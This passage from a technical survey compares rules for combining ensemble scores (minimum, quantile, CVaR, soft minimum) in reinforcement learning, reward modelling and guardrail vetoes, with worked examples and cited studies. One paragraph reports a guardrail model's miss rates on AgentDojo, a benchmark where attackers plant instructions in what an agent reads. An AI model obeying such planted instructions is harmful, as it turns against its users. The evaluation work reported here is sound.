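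| CartPole | 76 | 74 | 79 |
| LunarLander | 69 | 74 | 97 |

The box and the hull both take a minimum over the same number of networks, so the difference between their scores shows the effect of where the minimum is applied. On RiverSwim, the hull scores 11 points higher than the box. Most of that gain comes from data recorded by a risk-seeking policy, where the box scored 37 and the hull 64. With a risk-averse policy's data, both scored 49. On LunarLander, the hull scores only 5 points higher than the box and the ellipsoid 28 points higher, so most of the ellipsoid's advantage there must come from something other than where the minimum is applied.

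With ten times as much data, the box scored 97 on machine replacement, slightly ahead of the hull at 96 and the ellipsoid at 95. On five Atari games, the hull beat the box by 2 to 12 points, though with only three runs per game the smaller differences could be due to chance. On LunarLander, the hull took 0.42 seconds per training epoch, compared with 0.35 for the box and 0.56 for the ellipsoid. Policies trained with the box were less random throughout training on CartPole and LunarLander, as expected from a rule that doesn't reward hedging.

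### Caution inside a repeated update

The convex hull rule applies to the plan as a whole only within a single step. Value networks learn from targets that include an estimate for the next step. If that estimate is the ensemble's cautious result, the adversary can pick a different network at every step, and the caution accumulates.

Suppose each update lowers the next-step estimate by g, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much. The final estimate is then too low by

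γg + γ²g + γ³g + … = γg / (1 − γ)

which is 99g for γ = 0.99. With ten networks that each make a fresh normal error of standard deviation σ at every step, taking the minimum inside the update produces a total gap of about 152σ. If each network instead learns from its own estimates and the minimum comes only at the end, the errors partly cancel and the gap is about 11σ. The two methods agree if each network repeats the same error at every step.

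Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that putting caution inside the update can also have the opposite effect. They compared shared targets, where every network learns from the same cautious estimate, with independent targets, where each learns from its own. Their theorem covers mean minus one standard deviation and very wide networks that differ only in their random starting weights. After many updates, both methods give the same average value minus a penalty:

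independent: spread of ( b(1)d(1) + b(2)d(2) + … )

shared: b(1) × spread of d(1) + b(2) × spread of d(2) + …

Here d(k) is the part of a network's estimate at recorded step k that still depends on its starting weights, spread is the standard deviation across networks, and b(k) measures how strongly that step affects the estimate in question.

If every b(k) is positive, the shared penalty is at least as large as the independent one, which is the accumulation described above. But some b(k) can be negative, because a network can generalize so that raising its value at one recorded step lowers its value somewhere else. With weights of 1 and −0.5 on steps whose spreads are 1 and 3, the shared penalty is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Subtracting it raises the estimate, so disagreement becomes a bonus. The independent penalty is a standard deviation, so it can't be negative, and here it is 1.8 if the two errors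 are independent. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 small simulations with linear models, and after they excluded cases where the updates might diverge, 221 produced a bonus for at least one state and action.

They then built MSG, an algorithm with independent targets. On walking and hopping robots with four networks, sharing a mean-minus-deviation target did worse than using a single network, while sharing a minimum did as well as MSG. With 64 networks, the shared minimum got much worse on seven of the 12 datasets, while MSG stayed the same. The difference was larger on tasks where a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and gets a reward only at the end, and both kinds of shared target failed completely there. On the two hardest maze datasets, MSG scored about 72 with 64 networks, compared with 40 and 48 for the best earlier method.

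MSG subtracted four or eight standard deviations, so its success doesn't come from mild caution. For some tasks it also needed an extra penalty on actions outside the data. Shared targets can work too. SAC-N, which uses them with a minimum that the theorem doesn't cover, did well with up to 500 networks on similar robot datasets.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

A rule applied by plan can recommend a plan that the same rule rejects halfway through. The risky plan in the earlier example has a minimum of 5 by plan, and both members score the safe alternative at 3, so an agent using the minimum by plan starts the risky one. Once the agent sees which situation has arisen, one member scores the rest of the plan at 0, and the minimum drops to 0. The agent then switches to the safe alternative if it still can, even though it has learned nothing about which member is right.

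CVaR has the same problem when it is applied to random outcomes instead of ensemble members. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with α = 0.1. The first move gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice. Going right then gives 0 for certain, and going left gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, the worst tenth of outcomes are those that reach the second choice. Going left averages 0.7 over them and going right averages 0, so the agent plans to go left. Once it reaches the second choice, the worst tenth of outcomes from going left is −2, which is worse than 0, so it goes right.

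One way to keep the agent to its original plan is to adjust α along the way. In the example, α rises from 0.1 to 1 at the second choice, because the agent is already in its worst tenth of outcomes. But the state and the adjusted α don't always determine the right action. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example in which agents that start with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 reach the same state with the same adjusted α, and each needs a different action there.

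The other remedy is to nest the rule, so that each step takes CVaR over the CVaR values of the next. This keeps plans consistent but compounds the caution. In a two-step example from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), with α = 0.5, CVaR of the total cost is 3 and nested CVaR is 4. Nesting can multiply a probability by 1/α at every step, so with α = 0.1 a one-in-a-thousand sequence of three events can decide the result. In a longer version of Gagne and Dayan's problem, the nested rule selects a guaranteed loss of 4 over an extremely remote chance of losing 5. Pariente and Indelman use nested CVaR anyway because it takes less computation, but their bound on its sampling error contains powers of 1/α that grow with the number of remaining steps.

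Most coherent rules face this choice between consistency and compounding. According to Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, the mean and the worst case are the only coherent rules depending solely on the distribution of outcomes for which the nested and whole-plan values can agree. The soft minimum isn't coherent, and it avoids the conflict if there is no discounting. Its result V for the later steps satisfies

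exp(−tV) = average of exp(−t × score)

so averaging exp(−tV) over the first step gives the average over all outcomes, and nesting changes nothing.

These exceptions concern only chance. Under the minimum over members, the agent still abandoned the risky plan, because that rule averages over chance before taking the lowest member's score. Changes in the agent's credences as it learns can also cause inconsistency, since a plan that was best under the old credences may not be best under the new ones. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) handles this by nesting CVaR over the current posterior at each stage, so the plan already allows for what the agent will learn.

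## Which rules can be optimized by gradient?

Whether gradient-based training needs the aggregation rule to have a derivative depends on where the rule enters the calculation.

### When the rule needs no derivative

Policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, sample outputs, score them and make the high-scoring ones more probable. The training step is

average over sampled outputs of (combined score − baseline) × gradient of ln(probability of the output)

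where the baseline is typically the average combined score. The rule supplies only the combined score, so the minimum and the quantile work as well as any smooth rule. The quantile's lack of concavity does no harm here either, because the objective is a plain average of combined scores, weighted by the outputs' probabilities.

The rule can still make the scores uninformative. Suppose 17 members each check one requirement, giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and each output passes each requirement independently with probability 0.8. The minimum is 1 only if the output passes all 17, which happens 2.3 percent of the time. In a group of 16 sampled outputs, there is a 69 percent chance that none passes all 17. Every output then has a minimum of 0 and the model learns nothing from that step, although the mean would still separate an output with one failure from an output with six.

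*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) trains language models on up to 17 such criteria with the soft minimum. It largely avoids the problem by standardizing each criterion's scores within the group before combining them. But standardizing gives rare failures the lowest scores. If 15 of 16 outputs satisfy a criterion, the one that fails it gets about −3.9, whereas if only one output satisfies it, the 15 that fail get −0.26. An output's lowest standardized score therefore comes from the easiest criterion it fails, and the criterion that the model fails most often gets no extra weight. In one of the paper's tests, the weakest criterion got 0.92 of an equal share of the weight under the minimum and 1.01 under the soft minimum.

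### Each member's share of the gradient

The rule's derivative matters when gradients flow through the members. SAC-N, for example, adjusts its policy in the direction that raises the lowest of its value networks' estimates. The derivative also matters when a developer applies the rule to whole-plan averages, even if sampled outputs supply each member's average. In both cases the chain rule gives

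gradient of the result = w(1) × gradient of s(1) + … + w(N) × gradient of s(N)

where w(i) is the rate at which the result changes as member i's score changes.

For most of the rules, these rates are the weights that the imaginary adversary chooses. This follows from a theorem that J. M. Danskin published in 1967. If only one choice of permitted weights minimizes a total, the derivative of the minimum equals the derivative of the total with those weights held fixed. The adversary would adjust its weights slightly after a small change in the scores, but the adjustment has no first-order effect because the weights already minimized the total. Any penalty on the adversary also drops out of the derivative, since it depends on the weights and not on the scores.

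The table gives each derivative and its value for five equally weighted members that score an action 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The settings are α = 0.4, λ = 1 for the standard deviation, λ = 0.5 for the variance and t = 1. Z is again the average of exp(−t × score).

| Rule | Derivative for member i | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
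| Mean | p(i) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Minimum | 1 for the lowest, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantile | 1 for the member at the quantile, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR | p(i)/α below the quantile, the remainder at it, 0 above | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean − λσ | p(i) × (1 − λ(s(i) − mean)/σ) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Mean − λσ² | p(i) × (1 − 2λ(s(i) − mean)) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
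| Soft minimum | p(i) × exp(−t × s(i)) / Z | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Each row adds up to 1, apart from rounding. This restates the shift axiom, since raising every score by a small amount must raise the result by the same amount.

### The minimum at a tie

The gradient of the minimum is the gradient of the lowest-scoring member, so the other members have no effect until one of them becomes the lowest. Suppose two members score a policy with a single parameter θ at 2θ and 1 − θ. The minimum is highest at θ = 1/3, where the two scores cross at 2/3. Its slope is 2 to the left of that point, where 2θ is the lower score, and −1 to the right, where 1 − θ is lower.

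The slope does not shrink as θ approaches the best point, so θ does not converge with a fixed step size. If each step is 0.1 times the slope, starting from θ = 0, θ moves to 0.2 and then cycles through 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. During this cycle, the minimum is always 0.6 or 0.5 and never reaches 0.67.

At θ = 1/3 both members tie, so the adversary has many equally good choices of weights and Danskin's theorem gives only one-sided slopes. A weight of 1/3 on the first member and 2/3 on the second gives a combined slope of zero, which confirms that this is the best point. But an optimizer doesn't have those weights in advance. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) by convention averages the slopes of the tied members. Here that average is 0.5, so an optimizer that reached the best point exactly would step away from it.

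Shrinking the steps over time makes the method converge, but ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times as many steps. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024), which deals with the equivalent problem of minimizing the largest of several losses, notes that such methods need on the order of 1/ε² steps to get within ε of the best value, even when every loss is smooth and convex.

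### Rounding off the corner

The soft minimum has a derivative everywhere as long as the members do. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) derives the same kind of gradient for training on many examples, where each example's weight grows exponentially with its loss, so the weight concentrates quickly. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example with one exponential of 1,000 and others of at most 1. With ten equal members, the one with the large exponential would hold at least 99 percent of the weight, and its score would need to be only 6.9/t below the rest.

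The soft minimum lies above the minimum by at most (ln N)/t. The average of exp(−t × score) contains the lowest member's term with weight 1/N, so

average of exp(−t × score) ≥ (1/N) × exp(−t × minimum)

and taking −(1/t) × ln of both sides gives

soft minimum ≤ minimum + (ln N)/t

With ten members, the gap is at most 2.3 for t = 1 and 0.23 for t = 10. *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (2025) shows that no equally smooth approximation can do much better.

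A larger t brings the soft minimum closer to the minimum but makes the bend sharper. For members whose scores are straight lines, the curvature is t times the variance of their slopes, taken under the soft minimum's weights. In the two-member example, the soft minimum peaks at

θ = 1/3 + (ln 2)/(3t)

and its curvature there is −2t. With t = 5 and the same step size of 0.1, gradient ascent settles near θ = 0.38 after about four steps. The minimum at that point is 0.62, which is better than anything in the cycle above. With t = 20 the peak is at 0.345, closer to the right answer, but a step size of 0.1 now overshoots the bend and the oscillation returns. The step size has to be below 1/t.

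Smoothing still saves time overall, because accelerated gradient methods, which carry momentum from step to step, work well on smooth functions. If every member's score is smooth and concave, and the developer chooses t to suit the desired accuracy ε, these methods need on the order of 1/ε steps instead of 1/ε². Neural networks aren't concave, so for them this comparison is only a rough guide.

A developer can also raise t during training. Montero and colleagues increase it steadily from 0.5 to 2.0 over 300 steps, so that the objective starts near the mean and shifts towards the weakest criteria. Since they apply the rule to sampled outputs, smoothness isn't the reason. A small t early on lets several criteria influence each update. They also offer a rule of thumb for the scale of t, which sets the variance penalty (t/2) × σ² equal to the typical size of the lowest score:

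t = 2 × average size of the lowest score / average variance across criteria

This was about 4.4 in their runs, so their schedule ends well below it. They chose the schedule from single training runs, in which starting at 1.0 instead of 0.5 led to a score of zero.

### The quantile can climb the wrong hill

The quantile also equals one member's score at each θ, but its graph can have corners that point downwards. Suppose three members score a policy at 3θ, −θ and 10, with θ between −1 and 1, and α = 0.5. The quantile is the second-lowest score, which is the larger of 3θ and −θ. It equals 1 at θ = −1, falls to 0 at θ = 0 and rises to 3 at θ = 1. Gradient ascent from θ = −0.5 moves left and stops at θ = −1, where the quantile is only 1, although every member's score is linear in θ.

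CVaR at the same level counts the lowest score in full and the second lowest at half weight. In this example it rises throughout, from −1.67 at θ = −1 to 0.33 at θ = 1, so gradient ascent finds the best point from any start. *On the Global Minimization of the Value-at-Risk* makes the same contrast for portfolios, where minimizing CVaR is a convex problem and minimizing the quantile is not. Javed and colleagues cite a proof that optimizing a policy for a quantile is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

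The quantile's derivative is zero for every member below it, so nothing in the gradient opposes a change that makes those members' scores worse. Smoothing hardly helps with this. One way to smooth is to replace each score by a normal distribution of width h around it and take the quantile of the mixture. The member's weight is then proportional to

p(i) × exp( −(s(i) − quantile)² / (2h²) )

For the scores 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with α = 0.4 and h = 1, the smoothed quantile is 2.43. The members at 2, 3 and 4 have weights of 0.43, 0.40 and 0.14, and the lowest member has only 0.02. If the lowest member's score fell further, its weight would shrink towards zero. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses a related method from earlier work, which smooths the loss function that trains a network to predict quantiles so that the loss always has a derivative.

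Another approach writes the quantile as a difference of two CVaRs. With N equal members, k × CVaR at k/N is the sum of the k lowest scores, so the kth lowest score is

k × CVaR at k/N − (k − 1) × CVaR at (k − 1)/N

In plan B, nine members score 8 and one scores −10, so the two lowest scores average −1 and the second-lowest score is 2 × (−1) − 1 × (−10) = 8. *Multi-period Value-at-Risk Constrained Portfolio Optimization via DC Programming* (Nguyen, 2026) proves a version of this identity for unequal probabilities. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (Bao, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent difference between two sums of top-ranked values to rewrite a quantile constraint so that subgradient methods can handle it.

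The identity is useful because both CVaRs are concave when the members are. An algorithm can replace the subtracted CVaR by its tangent at the current point. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the new objective never exceeds the quantile. It is also concave, which makes it easier to maximize. Repeating the replacement and maximization can never lower the quantile. Nguyen proves a similar guarantee for a faster variant and shows that any point it converges to is critical, meaning that it satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but need not be the best point. In the three-member example, the two lowest scores add up to 2θ, and the lowest score at θ = −0.5 is 3θ. The new objective is 2θ − 3θ = −θ, so the algorithm moves to θ = −1 and stays there.

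### CVaR and its threshold

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev introduced a formula that gives CVaR without sorting the scores, as the maximum over a threshold v of v − (1/α) × the credence-weighted average of max(0, v − score). The slope of this expression in v is 1 − (credence of members scoring below v)/α, so it rises until a share α of the credence lies below v and then falls. The maximum is therefore at the α-quantile. If every member's score is concave in the policy's parameters, the expression is jointly concave in those parameters and v, so any local maximum is also a global one.

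CVaR is not differentiable where members tie at the threshold, but a subgradient, which can be used in place of the gradient there, is easy to find. Members below the threshold get weight p(i)/α, and members at the threshold share the rest of the total weight of 1.

An optimizer can either solve for v exactly before each step or train v by gradient along with the policy. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) trains v with a learning rate of 0.01 to control the worst tenth of a robot's trajectories. Training v by gradient distorts the policy's steps when v lags behind the scores. If v is below every score, no score counts, and the policy's gradient from this term is zero until v rises above the lowest score. If v is above every score, they all count, and at α = 0.1 the gradient is ten times that of the mean.

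Even with an exact threshold, few samples contribute to the gradient. Luo and Delage explain that when CVaR is applied to random trajectories, each update uses only the worst share α of those sampled. The policy therefore learns nothing from successful trajectories, a problem known as "blindness to success". The gradient can also vanish when all the bad trajectories have the same return. To address this, they add the average of the quantiles below α to the objective. This average equals CVaR, so the goal stays the same, but the quantiles can be learned step by step from all the data.

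CVaR over ensemble members still uses every sampled trajectory, because each member scores all of them, but it drops the members whose scores are above the threshold. If the members' gradients contain independent noise of equal size, the noise in the combined gradient is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For ten equal members, that square root is 0.32 under the mean, 0.71 under CVaR at 0.2 and 1 under the minimum.

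A faulty member causes a worse loss of gradient. Suppose one of ten members has failed and returns −100 for every input, while the others give nearly equal scores around 8. The failed member's score is constant, so its gradient is zero and any weight placed on it is wasted. The mean places 10 percent of the weight on it, the mean minus one standard deviation 40 percent, and CVaR at 0.2 50 percent. The minimum and the soft minimum at t = 1 place essentially all of the weight on it, so training stops.

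### CVaR in a policy gradient

Javed and colleagues turned the whole-plan objective of BROIL, a blend of mean and CVaR over reward functions, into a policy-gradient method called PG-BROIL. BROIL's linear program couldn't handle continuous movements or unknown dynamics. Let m be the share of the objective that goes to the mean. One round of PG-BROIL works like this:

1. Run the current policy and record a set of trajectories.
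2. Score every trajectory under each reward function, and average over trajectories to get that function's value for the policy.
3. Find the threshold v. The formula is made of straight segments that meet at the members' values, so it is enough to try each of those values and keep the best.
4. Give reward function i the weight m × p(i), and add (1 − m) × p(i)/α if its value is at or below the threshold.
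5. For every action taken, compute its advantage under each reward function, meaning how much better it was than the policy's average behaviour from that point. Combine the advantages with the weights from step 4.
6. Make actions with a positive combined advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable, then start again.

Adding reward functions takes more computation but no more data from the robot, since all of them score the same trajectories.

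In one test, a robot travels to a goal past a gray region of uncertain value. Each step in the region is worth 50 with probability 0.4, 40 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.2, and −40 or −500 with probability 0.05 each, for an average of +5. With α = 0.1, CVaR gives the two worst reward functions a weight of 0.5 each, so a step in the region counts as −270. With an equal blend of mean and CVaR, it counts as −132.5. The robot went straight through the region when m was high and avoided it almost entirely when m was low.

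Training became unstable when nearly all the weight was on CVaR, and the policy trained on CVaR alone had neither a better mean nor a better CVaR than the one trained with m = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspect the abrupt cut-off in step 4, but they got similar results with the soft minimum, which has no cut-off, so it may not be the main cause. Their printed formula also mishandles ties, because it gives members at the threshold full weight instead of the remainder. If no sampled trajectory enters the gray region, all the reward functions give the policy the same value and count in full, which makes the CVaR part of the gradient 1/α times as long as it should be.

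The blend did well where demonstrations left the goal ambiguous. A simulated robot had to use three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations to learn to collect trash. With m = 0.8 and CVaR over the worst 5 percent, it collected 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 1.6 for a policy trained on the mean of the same posterior. Javed and colleagues report the result for the best value of m they tried, which somewhat overstates the blend's advantage.

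### Mean minus deviation

When all members agree, the derivative of mean − λσ is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. For example, if two members score θ and −θ, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is |θ|, which has a corner at θ = 0. Computing the square root's derivative there can produce an invalid number that spreads through the network. Adding a small constant to the variance before taking the root avoids this.

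When the members nearly agree, the derivative exists but is erratic. Each member's weight depends on how many standard deviations its score is from the mean, so scores of 4.999 and 5.001 get the same weights as scores of −5 and 15. If the remaining differences are noise, the weights are mostly noise too. Under the variance rule, the objective has no corner, and the weights approach the plain credences as the members come to agree.

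Both rules can give high scorers negative weights, as with the member that scored 6 in the table, so that lowering those scores raises the objective. If five members score an action 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11 and only the last score depends on the policy, training under the mean minus one standard deviation lowers the 11 to 1. To prevent this, a developer can keep λ within the limit for monotonicity or, under the variance rule, forbid negative weights.

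### Combining gradients instead of scores

Hu and colleagues study methods that combine the members' gradients directly, without first combining their scores. The best-known is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). In terms of scores to be maximized, it chooses the step d that maximizes

lowest predicted improvement of any member − half the squared length of d

where a member's predicted improvement is the product of its gradient with d. This applies the minimum to improvements instead of scores, and an adversary again picks weights that add up to 1. The solution is the shortest vector that any weighted average of the members' gradients can produce.

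Replacing the minimum with CVaR gives a new method, capped MGDA, which finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients with no weight above 1/(αN), the CVaR cap for equally weighted members. Hu and colleagues prove that MGDA and capped MGDA both approach a Pareto stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero, at a rate of one over the square root of the number of steps. Their proof covers any convex risk measure, which includes the soft minimum but not the quantile.

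Adding a constant to a member's scores doesn't change their gradient, so arbitrary offsets in the reward models don't affect these methods. But the methods no longer give priority to the lowest score. In the example with scores 2θ and 1 − θ, the gradients are 2 and −1 everywhere, and some weighted average of them is zero. MGDA therefore stops wherever it starts, even at θ = 0, where the minimum is 0 and the highest value it can reach is 2/3.

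The cap matters most when one gradient is wrong. Hu and colleagues trained a shared image classifier with gradients that ten clients computed on their own data, while an attacker added a noisy, sign-reversed copy of one client's gradient. MGDA gave each of the two opposing gradients nearly half the weight, so they almost cancelled and training made little progress. Capped MGDA reached substantially higher accuracy for the clients under attack and performed about as well as MGDA when there was no attacker. With ten gradients and a cap of 0.2, for example, two opposing gradients can take at most 0.4 of the weight, which leaves at least 0.6 for the other eight.

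In exchange, capped MGDA can choose a step that lowers some members' scores to first order, which MGDA never does. In the experiment, these conflicts grew as the cap became tighter.

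## What kind of veto does each rule amount to?

A developer can also use an aggregation rule to block any action whose combined score is below zero. Zero must then be the threshold of acceptability for every member, so that a member objects to an action by scoring it below zero. Each rule amounts to a condition on which members object and, for some rules, how strongly.

### From scores to vetoes

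Requiring a non-negative minimum score gives every member a veto, whatever its credence, because the minimum is non-negative exactly when every score is.

The quantile at level α blocks an action exactly when the objectors' combined credence is at least α. Suppose their combined credence is at least α, and let x be the highest score among them, which is negative. The members scoring x or less then have a combined credence of at least α, so the quantile is at most x and therefore negative. Conversely, if the quantile is negative, the members scoring at or below it have a combined credence of at least α, and they all object because their scores are negative.

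For CVaR, let P be the objectors' combined credence. If P is at least α, the lowest scores that carry a share α of the credence are all objections, so CVaR blocks the action, just as the quantile does. If P is smaller, CVaR also counts the lowest approving scores, with a combined credence of α − P. It blocks the action when

sum over objectors of p(i) × (distance of s(i) below zero) > (α − P) × average of those approving scores

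CVaR blocks every action the quantile blocks at the same level, as well as actions with few but strong objections. Objectors with less than α total credence can't always block an action, because high enough approving scores offset any objection.

The soft minimum is at least zero when the credence-weighted average of exp(−t × score) is at most 1. A member with credence p that scores an action at −d adds p × exp(td) to this average, and the other members' contributions can't be negative. The member therefore blocks the action once d exceeds ln(1/p)/t, whatever the others' scores. With t = 1, a member with a credence of 0.03 blocks any action it scores below −3.5, and one with a credence of one in a million blocks any action it scores below −13.8.

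Mean minus deviation allows an action when the mean is at least λσ. The rule can block an action that every member accepts, like the one with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11. Keeping λ within the limit for monotonicity (1/3 for ten equal members) prevents such blocks but gives little protection against objections. CVaR is never more than σ√((1 − α)/α) below the mean, so if an action passes with λ = √((1 − α)/α), its objectors hold less than α of the credence. Guaranteeing that they hold less than 5 percent requires a λ of about 4.4, while λ = 1/3 guarantees only that they hold less than 90 percent.

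### Five definitions of a boundary

Suppose a woman gave her address for a delivery, and an assistant program could now use it to send her a birthday card. The program's developer isn't sure what counts as violating her boundary and uses five definitions as ensemble members:

| An action violates her boundary if… | Credence | Verdict on the card |
|---|---|---|
| she has said not to do it | 0.40 | accepts |
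| she would refuse if asked | 0.30 | accepts |
| it harms her | 0.20 | accepts |
| it uses something she shared for another purpose | 0.07 | objects |
| it affects her and she did not agree beforehand | 0.03 | objects |

The objectors hold 0.10 of the credence, so an any-member veto or a 5 percent threshold blocks the card, but a 15 percent threshold allows it.

The other rules need scores. Let the three accepting definitions score the card at 2, and let the two objectors score it at either −0.5 or −4:

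| Rule | Objectors at −0.5 | Objectors at −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.75, allows | 1.4, allows |
| Minimum | −0.5, blocks | −4, blocks |
| Quantile, α = 0.05 | −0.5, blocks | −4, blocks |
| Quantile, α = 0.15 | 2, allows | 2, allows |
| CVaR, α = 0.15 | 0.33, allows | −2, blocks |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1, allows | −0.4, blocks |
| Soft minimum, t = 1 | 1.25, allows | −1.7, blocks |

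CVaR blocks the card when the objectors' score falls below −1, the soft minimum below about −2.2, mean minus deviation below −3, and the mean below −18.

Higher scores from the other members can reverse some of these blocks. If the accepting definitions score the card at 20 instead of 2, CVaR rises from −2 to 4 and mean minus deviation from −0.4 to 10.4, so both allow it. The soft minimum stays at −1.7, so it still blocks the card. A developer who doesn't want an action's benefits to offset a boundary violation can replace every positive score with zero. But then a single negative score makes the mean, CVaR and the soft minimum negative, so any member can veto an action under all three rules.

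### Splitting, copying and adding definitions

Under the minimum, all five definitions have equal power, although the largest credence is 13 times the smallest. Under a 15 percent threshold, each of the first three can block an action alone. The last two have no power, because their combined credence of 0.10 is below the threshold and each of the first three can block an action without them. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent lets the last two block an action together, and at 5 percent the fourth can block one alone.

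If someone splits the first definition into two versions with credences of 0.32 and 0.08, and both accept the card, every rule gives the same result as before. But if the woman once asked companies not to send her unsolicited mail, the version with credence 0.08 might count the card as unsolicited mail. If it does, the definitions that reject the card have a total credence of 0.18, which is above the 15 percent threshold, so the rule with that threshold blocks the card.

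Copying a definition doesn't change the minimum, but it can change the result under a threshold if each copy gets the original's full credence and the developer then rescales the total to 1. Two extra copies of the definition with the least credence raise the objectors' share from 10 to 15.1 percent, enough to block the card at the 15 percent threshold. Three extra copies of the one with the most credence instead lower the share from 10 to 4.5 percent, enough to allow the card at the 5 percent threshold.

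Under the minimum, a new definition gets a full veto, even with a credence of 0.001. Under a threshold, it has little power unless someone also takes credence away from the other definitions. The minimum therefore gives the most power to whoever writes the list of definitions, while a threshold gives it to whoever assigns the credences.

### How often the vetoes are wrong

Suppose ten independent members each object to 5 percent of harmless actions by mistake and miss 30 percent of real violations. With k objectors needed to block an action, which for equal members is the quantile at k/10, the error rates are:

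| Objectors needed | Harmless actions blocked | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.0006% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 0.014% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.16% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 0.0003% | 15% |

The 40 percent in the first row is 1 − 0.95^10, and with a hundred members it would be 99.4 percent. False vetoes outnumber correct ones when violations are rare. If 1 percent of actions are violations, only 2.5 percent of the actions that an any-member veto blocks are violations, compared with 47 percent when a veto requires three members.

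The miss rates in the table depend heavily on the members judging independently. Suppose instead that all ten make the same judgement in a tenth of cases and judge independently in the rest, so that the correlation between any two members is 0.1. Each member's error rates are still 5 percent on harmless actions and 30 percent on violations. An any-member veto now misses 3 percent of violations, about 5,000 times as many as before, and still blocks 37 percent of harmless actions. Requiring three objectors also misses about 3 percent of violations but blocks only 1.5 percent of harmless actions. At a correlation of 0.5, both rules miss 15 percent of violations. Even a small correlation therefore removes most of the any-member veto's advantage but leaves most of its false vetoes.

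Real guardrails can have higher error rates than these. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It missed 15 percent of a curated set of violations and blocked 9 percent of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an AI agent reads, it missed 46 percent and wrongly blocked 10 percent. Ten independent members with the AgentDojo error rates would block 65 percent of harmless actions under an any-member veto. But such guardrails would hardly be independent. *What Can Be Enforced?* attributes the misses to training on harmful content, which carries over only partly to the rules an agent has to follow. Other guardrails with similar training would probably miss similar violations.

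### The unilateralist's curse and unanimous juries

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can carry out an action alone. Each member estimates the action's value with some error. The most optimistic member decides whether it happens, so the group acts too often even if everyone means well. If any member can instead veto the action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group acts too rarely.

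Suppose an action's true value is 1 and ten members estimate it with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. Each member has a 16 percent chance of estimating a value below zero. If any such estimate vetoes the action, the ensemble blocks it 82 percent of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that members defer to the group to some degree. A developer can achieve something similar by lowering each member's veto threshold from 0 to about −1.6. This cuts false vetoes to 5 percent, but the ensemble then fails to block 3.5 percent of actions whose true value is −1. Using the mean with a threshold of zero produces either mistake only 0.08 percent of the time. A veto must therefore be justified on other grounds, such as errors that most members share or a correct member that the others would outvote.

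Juries that must be unanimous to convict also give every member a veto. If jurors vote on their own impression of the evidence, wrongful convictions are very rare. But Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that this no longer holds when jurors consider when their vote matters. A juror's vote decides the verdict only if all the others vote guilty, and then the others probably have good reasons. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and each of 12 jurors has an 80 percent chance of a correct impression. If 11 impressions point to guilt and one to innocence, the odds of guilt are 4^10 to 1, about a million to one, so the lone doubter should vote guilty.

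If every juror reasons this way, some who doubt the defendant's guilt will vote guilty. Suppose jurors want to convict only when guilt is at least 90 percent likely. In equilibrium, a juror whose own impression is that the defendant is innocent votes guilty 58 percent of the time. The jury then convicts 0.7 percent of innocent defendants, compared with four in a billion if every juror voted according to their own impression. It still acquits 65 percent of guilty defendants. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that as the jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent person goes to zero under majority rule but not under unanimity.

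The people who build the models may act strategically, even though the models themselves are fixed. Someone who knows that each definition carries a veto has a reason to write theirs more leniently, expecting the others to catch what it misses. If everyone does this, the ensemble may miss many more violations than one would predict from the error rates of sincerely written definitions.

### A hard veto over a sample

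When the members are a sample from a wider population of models, a plan that all of them accept may still face objections from models outside the sample. The scenario approach in optimization theory estimates how common those objections are. One draws N versions of an uncertain constraint at random and finds the best plan that satisfies all of them. In *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), Marco Campi and Simone Garatti gave the best possible general guarantee for convex problems. If the plan has d adjustable numbers, the probability that more than a share ε of the population objects to it is at most

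sum over i from 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) × ε^i × (1 − ε)^(N − i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of N.

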